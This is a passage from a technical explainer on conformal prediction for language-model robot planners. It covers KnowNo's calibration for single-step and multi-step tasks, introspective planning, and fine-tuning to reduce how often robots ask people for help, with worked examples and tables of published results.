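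Sadinle and colleagues also explain why the smallest-set rule sometimes keeps nothing, as in the 50% row of the worked example. When the required coverage is low, the rule can meet it without keeping any options for a hard task, where each option would add little coverage. They propose either filling an empty set with the top choice of an ordinary classifier, or lowering the thresholds step by step until no set is empty. The first remedy is risky for a robot. In the 50% row, the robot would put the Coke in the top drawer without asking, even though that option had failed the threshold. KnowNo avoids this by treating an empty set as a reason to ask.

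### When several options are acceptable

The proof above assumed one correct option per task. But if someone says "Bring me a cola" and there is a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter, either will do. The robot needs no more information, unlike in the drawer case, where the person has one drawer in mind but doesn't say which.

Ren and colleagues change only one step of the calibration when a task has several acceptable options. The labeller marks all of them, and the nonconformity score becomes one minus the highest of their scores. If three bags of chips are all acceptable and score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the task's nonconformity score is 0.60. It would have been 0.80 if the labeller had marked only the last bag as correct. Labelling many tasks that way would lower the threshold and make the robot ask more often without any benefit.

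The guarantee also holds when a task has several acceptable options. Picking the highest-scored acceptable option is a fixed rule applied to each task separately, so if the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the tasks paired with their picked options are too. By the standard conformal argument, the prediction set then contains the picked option at the target rate. Because the set keeps every option scored above a threshold, it contains the picked option whenever it contains any acceptable option. The probability that the set contains the picked option therefore equals the probability that it contains at least one acceptable option.

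If the set has a single option and it is the picked one, the robot carries out an acceptable action. If there are several, the person can choose any acceptable one. (In a plan with several steps, the choice also affects what comes next, and the person has to choose more carefully.)

In one of the printed kitchen examples, a person asks for a bag of chips, and the counter has multigrain, rice and jalapeño chips, all of which are acceptable. KnowNo kept only the multigrain option, so the robot could fetch those chips without asking, as intended.

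The change does not stop the robot from asking when the answer makes no difference. If the multigrain chips scored 0.40, the rice chips 0.35 and the threshold were 0.30, both would stay in the set, and the robot would ask even though the person would be happy with either. The decision to ask depends only on how many options pass the threshold, so the robot asks whether the near tie is between two good answers or between a right drawer and a wrong one.

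## Extending the guarantee to plans of several steps

The procedure described so far suits a robot that makes one decision per task, but many instructions need several. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot sorts three toy foods onto two plates, one at a time, and the model plans again after each move. A user who sets a target of 85% for this robot wants all three items on the right plates in 85% of tasks.

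### Why one-step calibration fails

The steps of a task are not exchangeable, so the usual guarantee does not hold if an engineer treats each step as a separate task, pools the steps from all the calibration tasks and computes one threshold. Steps in the same task share the same person and the same foods, so a model that wrongly predicts the person's preference at the first step may well do so again at the second. Each action also changes the next scene. After the robot puts the egg on a plate, two items remain on the table. If it chose the wrong plate, no correctly executed calibration task contains the resulting scene.

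Even if the pooled threshold did cover 85% of steps, it would cover whole tasks less often. If the steps were independent, it would cover all three steps in only 61% of tasks (0.85³), and all ten steps of a longer task only 20% of the time.

One solution is to divide the permitted error among the steps. For a three-step task and a target of 85%, the engineer would calibrate each step separately with ε = 0.05. The chances of a miss then add up to at most 15%, however the steps are related. Ren and colleagues consider this approach, which earlier work on robot motion had used, too conservative. If the same tasks tend to go wrong at several steps, the sum counts them several times. Longer plans also need more calibration data. With 400 calibration tasks and more than 60 steps, the error allowed per step is smaller than 1/401, so the prediction set includes every option.

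### Scoring a task by its worst step

KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one data point.

1. Collect N tasks and label each from start to finish. At every step, the model writes and scores its options, a person marks the correct one, and the next scene is the one that follows from that action.
2. For each task, find the lowest score that any of its correct actions received. One minus this number is the task's nonconformity score.
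3. Sort the N nonconformity scores and read off q̂ as before, with the same correction for the calibration set.
4. On a new task, apply the threshold 1 − q̂ at every step, and act or ask as before.

If fₜ(y) is the model's score for option y at step t, and yₜ is the correct option at that step, the nonconformity score of a task with T steps is:

κ = 1 − min(f₁(y₁), f₂(y₂), …, f_T(y_T))

The rank argument still holds because whole tasks are exchangeable, even though their steps are not. N is the number of tasks, so longer plans require more labels per task but not more tasks. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step tasks, or 36 seconds per task, compared with 13.5 seconds for a one-step task.

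The tasks can also differ in length, since the number of steps is part of each random draw. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses the worst-step score and single threshold for missions with different numbers of steps.

### Why one threshold works at every step

Calibrating on whole tasks gives a guarantee about whole plans. The set of all plans whose lowest step score is at least 1 − q̂ contains the correct plan at the target rate. The robot cannot build this set at the start because it has not seen the later scenes, so it can only build a set of options at each step. The guarantee carries over if combining these sets always produces the same set of plans.

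Write Cₜ for the set of options that pass the threshold at step t. For any plan (y₁, …, y_T), the following statements are equivalent:

- The plan is in the whole-plan set.
- min(f₁(y₁), …, f_T(y_T)) ≥ 1 − q̂.
- fₜ(yₜ) ≥ 1 − q̂ at every step t.
- yₜ is in Cₜ at every step t.

The second and third lines are equivalent because the smallest of several numbers reaches a threshold exactly when all of them do. The whole-plan set therefore consists of every plan the robot can build by choosing one option from its set at each step. With five options at each of three steps, there are 125 possible plans, but the robot never has to list them.

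Using the minimum score across steps lets the robot drop a low-scoring option at once, because later steps cannot make up for a low score. An average would not allow this. If the correct options scored 0.20, 0.95 and 0.95, their average would be 0.70, but the robot would have to decide at the first step whether to keep the option scoring 0.20, without knowing that two high scores would follow.

Using the minimum does weaken another of Ren and colleagues' claims, that the prediction sets are as small as possible on average if the scores are true probabilities. The probability of a whole plan is the product of its step probabilities, which can rank plans differently from the minimum. A plan with three steps at 0.6 has a minimum of 0.6 and a product of about 0.22. A plan with one step at 0.5 and two certain steps has a minimum and a product of 0.5, so it ranks lower by the minimum but higher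 by the product. The two measures are equal only when at most one step is uncertain, so the theorem about smallest sets does not cover most tasks with several uncertain steps. A robot could apply a threshold to the running product instead, but then the score an option needed would depend on earlier steps.

### Why calibration needs only correct sequences

Every step in the calibration sequences is correct, but a working robot sometimes makes mistakes and then faces scenes that the calibration data doesn't include. The proof therefore considers the path that the new task would follow if every step were correct. This path comes from the same distribution as the calibration paths, so all its correct options pass the threshold at the target rate.

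Suppose the prediction set contains the correct option at every step along the correct path. At the first step, the robot takes that option, with or without asking for help, and reaches the next scene on the path. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the task is finished.

If one of the correct options fails the threshold, the robot may leave the correct path at that step. The task already counts as a failure at that point, and the error rate ε allows for it whatever happens next, so nobody has to collect examples of scenes that follow a mistake. This saves a lot of labelling, because a three-step task with five options per step could lead to 31 scenes where the robot has to choose (1 + 5 + 25), and only three of them are on the correct path.

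The guarantee therefore covers how often the robot stays on the correct path, but not what it does after leaving that path. A robot that has put a pretzel on the wrong plate keeps using a threshold calibrated for other scenes and may make further mistakes without asking. A wrong answer from the person can have the same effect. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extend the method to teams of robots in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. They note that such an answer may cause a distribution shift, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions.

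### Three-step tasks worked by hand

Suppose a food-sorting robot handles its three items in a fixed order, so that each step has one correct option. The table gives invented scores for the correct options in nine calibration tasks.

| Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
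| 4 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

For a target of 80%, without the correction for the calibration set, the threshold is set by the nonconformity score at position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, counting from the lowest. That score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so the threshold is 0.38. In eight of the nine tasks, every correct option is at or above this threshold.

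Pooling the 27 steps would have given a different threshold, 0.72, at position ⌈28 × 0.8⌉ = 23. At that threshold, 23 of the 27 correct options pass, which is above the 80% target. But the four that fail belong to four different tasks, so only five of the nine tasks are covered from start to finish.

Now the robot gets a new task with corn, a mango and a donut, and uses the threshold of 0.38.

- For the corn, the blue plate (for foods the person likes) scores 0.93 and nothing else passes. The robot puts the corn there.
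- For the mango, the blue plate scores 0.48 and the green plate 0.42. Both pass, so the robot asks, and the person chooses green.
- For the donut, the green plate scores 0.81 and nothing else passes. The robot finishes the task.

The three sets contain one, two and one options, so the whole-plan set contains two plans. The correct plan's lowest score is 0.42. If the robot had not asked for help, it would have followed the other plan and put the mango on the wrong plate.

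### What longer plans cost

A longer plan gives the model more chances to score a correct action poorly. Adding steps can lower the worst-step score but never raise it, and the threshold falls with that score. If steps were independent and equally difficult, the coverage needed at each step would rise with the number of steps as follows.

| Steps | Coverage per step needed for 85% over the whole task | Whole-task coverage if each step has 85% |
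|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 3.9% |

A user who wants 85% on ten-step tasks is in effect asking for 98.4% at each step. The threshold must be low enough to keep nearly every correct option, including those the model rated very poorly, so it also lets in many wrong ones. The robot then asks for help more often at each step, and there are more steps at which it may need to ask.

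The steps of a real task are seldom independent, which can lower the coverage each step needs. If the model does badly at all three steps of the same few tasks and well everywhere else, 85% coverage per step could be enough for 85% over whole tasks. Nobody has to estimate how closely the errors are related, because the worst-step scores already reflect it.

When tasks vary in length, the coverage target applies to the average over all tasks. Suppose half the tasks have one step and half have ten, with independent steps of equal difficulty. Average coverage of 85% then means about 97% for the short tasks and 73% for the long ones. An engineer who needs 85% on long tasks would have to calibrate on those alone.

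Long tasks can also make the model worse at each decision. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that never asked for help and always took the model's highest-scored action. With GPT-3.5, it planned 96% of single deliveries correctly, but only 40% of missions with two deliveries and 14% of those with four to six. If it had planned each delivery independently with 96% accuracy, it would have planned about 92% of the two-delivery missions correctly. Some of the longer missions also required the deliveries in a certain order, which may account for part of the drop.

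Wang and colleagues built HERACLEs, a system in which a separate logic-based planner gives the language model one sub-task at a time. In one test, a robot using Llama 2-13b had to deliver four objects in any order, with a target of 90%. The help rate was 10% when each delivery was a separate sub-task. It rose to 35% when the model had to plan two deliveries together, 50% with three, and 85% with all four, at which point the system is essentially KnowNo.

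The robot had four deliveries to make every time, so a longer mission cannot explain the increase. The model had more to keep track of within each sub-task. HERACLEs also had fewer ways to avoid asking for help, because when the model is uncertain, it first looks for another sub-task and asks a person only if there is none. The figures are averages over ten trials, and Llama 2-13b is a fairly weak model. But KnowNo also asked for help often on a larger set of 111 missions, most of them with four to six deliveries. Its help rate at a target of 90% was 81% with Llama 2-13b and 67% with the newer Llama 3-8b, rising to 87% and 71% at a target of 95%.

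### When several sequences are acceptable

A person who wants a robot to sort three foods rarely cares about the order, so all six orders are usually acceptable. When a one-step task has several acceptable options, KnowNo calibrates on the highest-scored one. Applying this rule separately to each step of a longer task doesn't work, because the acceptable options at the second step depend on what the robot did at the first, such as whether it has already moved the corn.

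Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable sequences as a tree and keep one branch. At the first step of a calibration task, they take the acceptable option that the model scored highest. They then move to the resulting scene, take the highest-scored acceptable option there, and continue to the end. This fixed rule gives each task a single sequence, and calibration proceeds as before.

The guarantee then applies to that branch, so the robot has to follow it once deployed. If the prediction set holds only the branch's option, this happens automatically. If the robot asks, the person has to pick the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, even if they would be just as happy with another. For example, if "put the corn on the blue plate" scores 0.45, "put the donut on the green plate" scores 0.40, and both are acceptable, the person has to choose the corn. Ren and colleagues' solution is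 to list the options in order of score and ask the person to choose the highest one that is correct.

This is an odd requirement for someone who has no interest in the model's scores. Choosing the donut is not a mistake in the task, but it takes the next scene off the calibrated branch, so the proof no longer applies. In food sorting, the harm is probably small, since the same decisions remain in a different order. It could be greater in a task where the first choice makes the later ones harder.

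Another rule requires the prediction set to contain every acceptable option. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) does this by taking the lowest score among all the acceptable options across all the steps. Under this rule, the three bags of chips that scored 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 in the earlier example would have a nonconformity score of 0.80, instead of KnowNo's 0.60. Higher nonconformity scores lower the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

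Yuan and colleagues partly intend the robot to ask more questions. They don't want it to guess what the person left unsaid, so for an instruction such as "move the cup to a bin" they mark both bins as correct and want the robot to ask which one. On tasks with two or three decisions, they report that their preferred way of scoring options met the 85% coverage target, although each test set had only 40 examples. Marking both options as correct suits a person who has one bin in mind, but it makes the robot ask needlessly when someone would be happy with either of two colas. The person's choice also still determines the next scene, so acceptable actions in the calibration tasks would have to be chosen the same way the person chooses them.

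### Sorting food with a robot arm

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. Each trial began with three toy foods, drawn from a collection of 28, on a table. The robot had to put the foods that a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The person mostly preferred healthy food, and liked apples and pears but disliked peaches and mangoes. The prompt gave the person's opinion of only ten of the 28 foods.

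The target was 75%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues ran the cumulative-score rule from the kitchen examples. Because this rule has no calibration, they first searched in simulation for the cut-off that gave the same rate of planning errors as KnowNo. That cut-off was 58%. Each method had 50 trials on the physical arm.

| | KnowNo | Cumulative rule | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan success | 76% | 76% | 41% |
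| Task success | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a question | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its 75% target, with 38 correct plans in 50 trials. Task success was slightly lower because the arm failed to move an item in one trial. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times per three-step task, compared with 2.2 times under the cumulative rule. The comparison favored the cumulative rule because its level was set to 58%, which a user who wanted 75% would have had no reason to choose. With the level set to 75%, the robot asked for help on 87% of steps under that rule.

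Even so, KnowNo completed only four of its 50 trials without asking a question. The design of the test explains much of this. The prompt left out the person's opinion of 18 of the 28 foods, so the person's preference was unknown for about 64% of the items on the table, and about 96% of trials included at least one such item. A robot that asked about exactly those items would have asked for help at about 64% of steps and could have planned every task correctly. KnowNo asked only a little less often and got 24% of its plans wrong, about as many as the target allowed.

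Such a rule works here only because the preferences form a list that software can check. KnowNo doesn't need a list, and the model can sometimes infer a preference that the prompt leaves out, for example that someone who likes pears probably likes apples. But some of KnowNo's questions may have been unnecessary, because any of the three foods could go first and KnowNo asks even when two correct moves are nearly tied.

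## Introspective planning: reasoning about ambiguity before scoring the options

When a model's scores don't reliably indicate the right action, KnowNo can reach its target only with a threshold so low that irrelevant options pass it. The robot then asks about instructions that are already clear. In one of Liang and colleagues' test scenes, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are next to a stove, and a person says, "Could you place the bowl on the stove?" Plastic could melt or catch fire, so the person must mean the metal bowl. With the target at 85%, KnowNo kept the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and "an option not listed here", so the robot would have asked for help.

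Introspective planning is meant to improve the scores before calibration sets the threshold. The model first writes a short explanation of which options fit the instruction and are safe, using similar examples for which people have supplied the right answers. KnowNo's scoring and thresholding then follow unchanged. The language model needs no further training.

### Building a library of explained examples

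An engineer builds the library of examples in advance. For each training task, the procedure is as follows.

1. The model writes a list of candidate actions, as in KnowNo.
2. A person supplies all the valid options for the task, whether there is one or several.
3. The model reads the scene, the instruction, the options and the correct letters, and writes an explanation of why those letters are correct.
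4. Software turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the whole example under it.

The prompt for step 3 includes three completed explanations as examples. In one, an orange soda and a Pepsi are on the counter, and the person says "Put that drink in the top drawer." The correct options are the two that put a drink in the top drawer, and the explanation is that "drink" could mean either one.

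The model therefore has the answer before it writes the explanation. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. Two earlier methods, Retrieval-Q-CoT and Auto-CoT, collect their examples with chain-of-thought prompting, and Liang and colleagues found that many of the resulting explanations were misleading.

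Supplying the answer prevents the model from justifying a wrong option, but it doesn't ensure a good explanation of the right one. In one stored example, the task is to warm food in a microwave, with a choice of plastic, ceramic and melamine plates. The correct answers are plastic and ceramic, but the explanation only repeats that these two are valid and gives no reason for excluding melamine, so it provides little information about which plates are safe.

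### From a new instruction to a prediction set

When the robot receives a new instruction, software computes its embedding and finds the three stored instructions closest to it. These three examples go into the prompt, and the model writes the options and an explanation for the new scene. The model then receives a second prompt containing the scene, the options and its explanation, and must answer with a single letter, as in KnowNo.

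In one published example, a person asks the robot to dry an iPad in the microwave. The three retrieved examples are about drying a shirt in the microwave, warming food on plates and microwaving a bowl. The shirt example includes an explanation that the request is unsafe and that the right choice is "an option not listed here". The model reasons the same way about the iPad and picks the same option.

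The search compares instructions, not scenes. For "Place the bowl in the microwave," it may retrieve an example with the same words but different bowls, and the model then has to adapt the explanation to what is on the counter.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the scoring step with the request "Please bake some cookies for me!" and a choice of glass, metal and plastic trays. In its explanation, the language model rules out plastic and accepts the other two. The metal tray then scores 0.58, the glass tray 0.32 and the plastic tray 0.04. Only the metal and glass trays score above the threshold of 0.15, so the robot asks which one to use.

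Here the explanation leaves the scores divided between the two options, which is correct because both are valid. In another test scene, the person asks for "the sponge" when there is a clean one and a dirty one. KnowNo kept only the clean sponge, while introspective planning identified the ambiguity and kept both.

### How better scores raise the threshold

Reasoning affects the prediction set by changing the scores on both the calibration tasks and the new task. The table gives invented scores for the correct option in nine calibration tasks. In the ambiguous tasks, the correct option is the one the person happened to have in mind.

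| Calibration task | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Clear 2 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Clear 3 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Clear 4 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Clear 5 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ambiguous 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous 3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Without the correction for the calibration set, the threshold for an 80% target is the eighth-highest score. That score is 0.12 without reasoning and 0.30 with it.

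In the bowl and stove example, suppose that without reasoning the metal bowl scores 0.48, the plastic bowl 0.27 and "an option not listed here" 0.15. All three pass the threshold of 0.12, so the robot asks. After an explanation that plastic is unsafe on a stove, the metal bowl might score 0.93 and the plastic bowl 0.04. Only the metal bowl passes the threshold of 0.30, and the robot puts it on the stove without asking. The two cookie trays, at 0.58 and 0.32, would both still pass, so the robot would ask which one to use.

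Once the clear tasks have high scores, the ambiguous ones determine the threshold. When a person could mean either of two drawers, the model can't work out which one by reasoning, so the intended drawer can't score much above 0.5 on average. If many of the robot's tasks are ambiguous, the threshold stays low.

With GPT-4 Turbo, Liang and colleagues found a lower q̂, and so a higher threshold, for introspective planning than for KnowNo at every target they plotted. Their plot of q̂ runs from 0.8 to 1, so the thresholds for both methods were still low, at 0.2 or below.

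### Why the library needs tasks of its own

Unlike KnowNo, introspective planning uses a library that depends on labelled data, and the guarantee requires the calibration tasks to be separate from that library.

If the same 400 tasks were used for both the library and calibration, the search for each calibration task would find that task's own entry, and the prompt would then contain its valid options and an explanation of them. A new task has no such entry. The calibration scores would therefore be better than the scores on new tasks, so the threshold would be too high and coverage could fall below the target. The rank argument would no longer hold, because the new task would be the only one scored without its answer in the prompt and so would not be equally likely to land in any position.

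With separate sets, the library is fixed before calibration, and the model treats calibration tasks and new tasks the same way. Chance duplicates are harmless because a new task is as likely as a calibration task to resemble a library entry. An engineer with few labelled tasks might instead use one set for both purposes and hide each task's own entry while scoring it. That would remove most of the problem, but the standard proof would not strictly apply, because the model would search one fewer entry for calibration tasks than for new tasks.

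Liang and colleagues do not state whether their knowledge base and calibration set were separate. They describe a "calibration or training dataset" of 400 examples, and elsewhere write that each set contains 400 tasks. This could mean 800 different tasks, as the guarantee requires, or the same 400 used for both.

Even if the sets did overlap, the effect may have been limited. The library stores all the valid options for a task, so an overlapping entry for "Put the Coke in the drawer" would list both drawers without indicating which one the person meant. The intended drawer would still get a low score, and scores like this largely determine the threshold. The results also show no obvious leak. In four comparisons at the same target, on two sets of kitchen tasks and with two models, introspective planning never had a lower success rate than KnowNo, which doesn't use a library and so can't have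 this leak. This evidence is indirect, so the guarantee for these experiments remains in some doubt without a clear statement that the sets were separate.

### Fewer questions about clear instructions

For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safe Mobile Manipulation. It extends KnowNo's office kitchen with an oven, a grill and a deep fryer, more kinds of cookware, and things that don't belong in any of them, such as laptops and socks. Some instructions look ambiguous but have only one safe reading, as with the two bowls and the stove. Others have several safe readings, as with the cookie trays. A few, such as "Put the metal bowl in the microwave", are unsafe on any reading, and for these the right choice is "an option not listed here".

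The experiment used 400 calibration tasks, 200 test tasks and a target of 85%. It measured the help rate, the over-ask rate and the exact set rate. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks anyway, and the exact set rate is the share of tasks whose prediction set contains exactly the options the instruction permits. The table shows the main results with GPT-4 Turbo, followed by three further tests on other combinations of tasks and model. Each cell gives KnowNo's figure first, then the figure for introspective planning.

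| Tasks and model | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Exact set rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 77.5% → 63.0% | 51.3% → 6.4% | 37.5% → 58.0% |
| Original kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% → 60.5% | 47.6% → 3.2% | 37.0% → 53.5% |
| Safety kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 94.0% → 71.5% | 88.5% → 9.0% | 10.0% → 51.0% |
| Original kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 74.5% → 59.5% | 61.9% → 11.1% | 25.0% → 51.5% |

The over-ask rates in the safety kitchen all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 78, so 78 of the 200 test instructions were evidently clear. With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo asked about 40 of these and introspective planning asked about five. Across all 200 tasks, questions fell from 155 to 126. The whole reduction therefore came from clear instructions, and the robot still asked about nearly all the ambiguous ones.

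A low help rate is not enough to show that a planner is good, because when most instructions are ambiguous, a good planner has to ask often, and one that asks less could be guessing. Success rates also miss irrelevant options, since a task counts as a success whenever the prediction set contains what the person wanted. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the person can still get the right drink, even though the apple does not fit the request. In the main experiment, 51.0% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained an option that did not follow the instruction. Introspective planning reduced this to 27.5%.

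The weaker model gained the most from the explanations. With GPT-3.5 in the safety kitchen, KnowNo asked for help on 69 of the 78 clear instructions, almost like a robot that always asks. Adding the explanations reduced this to seven.

These gains require more labelling and computation. Liang and colleagues tested smaller libraries with GPT-3.5 and found that about 100 examples were enough for satisfactory results on the original kitchen tasks. Larger libraries helped more in the safety kitchen, but results improved little beyond 200 examples. A user could therefore build a useful library with 100 to 200 labels instead of the 400 used in the main experiment, but would still need separate labels for the calibration set.

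On the original kitchen tasks, running KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo cost $4.80, compared with $9.80 for introspective planning without the calibration step. The retrieved examples made the prompts nearly twice as long, and the model generated about three times as much text. The person also has to wait for the model to finish writing its explanation before the robot can act or ask.

### The uncalibrated version did better

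Introspective planning can also be used without conformal prediction, in a version Liang and colleagues call direct prediction. The model still retrieves examples and writes an explanation, but then lists the options it considers valid. The robot acts if the model lists one option and asks for help if it lists more. This version uses no calibration set or threshold, and it lacks the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

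On the main benchmark, this simpler version was much better.

| GPT-4 Turbo, safety kitchen | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set rate | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Over 200 tasks, the direct version asked nine more questions than the calibrated version and had seven failures, compared with 25. It also did better on both safety measures and rarely acted when it should have asked.

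The figures for direct prediction are inconsistent. They show it asking for help on 135 tasks and on none of the 78 clear ones, but only 122 tasks were not clear. The help rate probably also includes tasks where the model chose only "an option not listed here", as it should for an unsafe instruction, even though the published definition counts only sets with more than one option. The gap between the two versions is too large for this discrepancy to affect the comparison.

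Liang and colleagues say that conformal prediction provides a guarantee of success but tends to be more conservative. They also point out that their calibration procedure treats the options as mutually exclusive, with one correct answer per task, even though an ambiguous instruction has several valid answers.

The mismatch probably explains more of the gap than caution does, because the calibrated version's prediction sets left out valid options as well as including wrong ones. Too much caution would only make the sets too large. Of the sets, 42% were inexact, but only 27.5% contained an option that didn't follow the instruction and 3% contained an unsafe option. Even if no set contained both, at least 11.5% of the sets were missing a valid option.

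Both kinds of error can come from asking for a single letter. Suppose the explanation concludes that the glass tray and the metal tray are both valid. The model can repeat this conclusion if asked to name the valid options, but if asked for one letter it has to choose, and it may give 0.90 to the metal tray and 0.08 to the glass one even though the explanation treats them as equal. If people want the less favoured option in half of the ambiguous tasks, those cases make up about 30% of all tasks in this benchmark. Meeting a target of 85% requires covering at least half of those cases, so the threshold has to be very low. Such a low threshold lets in invalid options on some tasks and still excludes valid options with even lower scores on others.

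Direct prediction depends heavily on the examples in its library. Liang and colleagues compared it with four other ways of prompting the model to name the valid options, all without calibration. The figures are exact set rates in the safety kitchen.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 73.5% | 47.0% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 79.0% | 55.5% |
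| Retrieved examples, reasoning written without the answers (Retrieval-Q-CoT) | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Examples chosen for variety, reasoning written without the answers (Auto-CoT) | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| Retrieved examples, reasoning written with the answers (introspective planning) | 93.0% | 80.0% |

The most useful comparison is between introspective planning and Retrieval-Q-CoT, because both retrieve examples with written reasoning. Telling the model the right answers while it built the library added 11.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 33 with GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, retrieving reasoning it had written unaided was no better than using no reasoning. The human labels evidently contribute more than the retrieval.

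### What the guarantee is worth

The direct version would apparently better serve a user who wants 85% success in this kitchen, even though it has no guarantee. It is a fixed procedure that succeeded on 193 of 200 test tasks, so an engineer can still put a statistical lower bound on its success rate. If those tasks were independent draws from the robot's usual work, and nobody adjusted the prompts to suit them, the success rate on such work is above about 92%, with 99% confidence. KnowNo's calibration uses the same confidence level and also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones.

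Conformal prediction lets users control the success rate. The direct version has no threshold to adjust, so a test can only measure the rate it achieves. If that rate is 92%, a user who needs 97% can't raise it, and one who would accept 75% can't trade the difference for fewer questions. With calibration, each user can choose a target, although a very high one may mean that the robot asks nearly every time.

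Calibration also compensates for a weak model. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 Turbo in the safety kitchen, the success rate of the simplest uncalibrated prompt fell from 82.5% to 69.5%. KnowNo's success rate stayed at 84.5%, while its help rate rose from 77.5% to 94.0%. Direct introspective planning also did fairly well with the weaker model, succeeding 91.0% of the time, but an engineer would have had to test it to know that.

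The guarantee's value therefore depends on how good the uncalibrated planner is. If the planner comfortably exceeds the user's target on a fresh set of labelled tasks, KnowNo's threshold may only make its questions worse, but if it falls short, calibration can help it reach the target by asking more. Liang and colleagues leave narrowing the gap between the calibrated and uncalibrated versions to future work.

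### Calibrating over whole sets of valid options

Liang and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch by calibrating on sets of options instead of single ones. In the cookie example, the correct answer would be the set containing the glass and metal trays. The model would no longer have to choose between two good answers, and an ambiguous task could score as high as a clear one.

Five options can form 31 non-empty sets. After writing its explanation, the model is given one of these sets and told to answer "Y" if it matches the valid options exactly, or "N" if it includes an invalid option or leaves out a valid one. The probability of "Y" is the set's score. Calibration then works as in KnowNo, with the true set of valid options in place of the single correct option.

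On a new task, the procedure keeps every set that reaches the threshold. The resulting collection is guaranteed to include the true set of valid options at the target rate. This guarantee is stronger than KnowNo's, because it means that every valid option appears somewhere in the collection at that rate. The robot then pools the options that appear in any of the kept sets, acts if there is only one, and asks for help otherwise.

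In tests with GPT-4 Turbo on the original kitchen tasks, the variant had a lower over-ask rate with introspective planning than with KnowNo or Retrieval-Q-CoT, at targets from 70% to 95%. But its prediction sets were very conservative and less useful than those from ordinary calibration. Liang and colleagues presented the variant as a strength in the February 2024 version of their paper. In the June version they list it among the limitations, though they still consider it the more suitable approach in principle.

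They do not explain why it was so cautious, but the pooling step is a likely cause. Suppose the metal bowl is the only valid choice for the stove, and the set containing just that bowl scores 0.90. If the set with both bowls scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.30, both sets stay, the pool contains two bowls, and the robot asks. Each option belongs to 16 of the 31 sets and enters the pool if any one of those sets stays.

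Several overlapping sets can also get a high probability of "Y", because the model judges each set in a separate query. By contrast, the probabilities of the five letters add up to at most one, so a high score for one option leaves little for the others. If the true set gets a low score on some calibration tasks, the threshold has to fall, and many nearly correct sets pass too. Ordinary calibration takes one query, but scoring every set takes 31, and each additional option roughly doubles that number.

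## Other ways to ask less or to use the method more widely

Introspective planning changes the language model's input without changing the model itself. Retraining the model, where possible, is another way to raise the scores of correct actions. Other researchers have the robot look around, consult another robot or switch to a different part of the job before it interrupts a person when several options pass the threshold. Such changes can reduce the number of questions, but some violate the conditions that the coverage guarantee depends on.

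### Training the planner to leave rivals below the threshold

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action without regard to where the threshold will lie. In CoFineLLM, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for any wrong action that would stay in the prediction set beside the correct one. Write p for the model's score for the correct action, r for the highest score of any other action (the rival), and τ for the threshold. The loss for one training step is then:

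loss = −log p + λ × [p ≥ τ] × max(0, r − τ)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The square bracket equals 1 if the correct action passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20, the correct action scores 0.60 and the rival scores 0.35. Both pass, so the robot would ask, and the penalty is 0.15 times λ. If the correct action scores 0.85 and the rival 0.10, there is no penalty. There is also no penalty if the correct action scores 0.10 and the rival 0.80, because the prediction set leaves out the correct action. In that case only the cross-entropy term acts, pushing the correct score up, and the penalty can apply only once that score passes the threshold.

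The penalty depends only on the strongest competing option. Removing a third or fourth option from the set doesn't reduce the penalty unless the second is removed too, so minimizing the loss tends to produce sets with a single option, and therefore a lower help rate.

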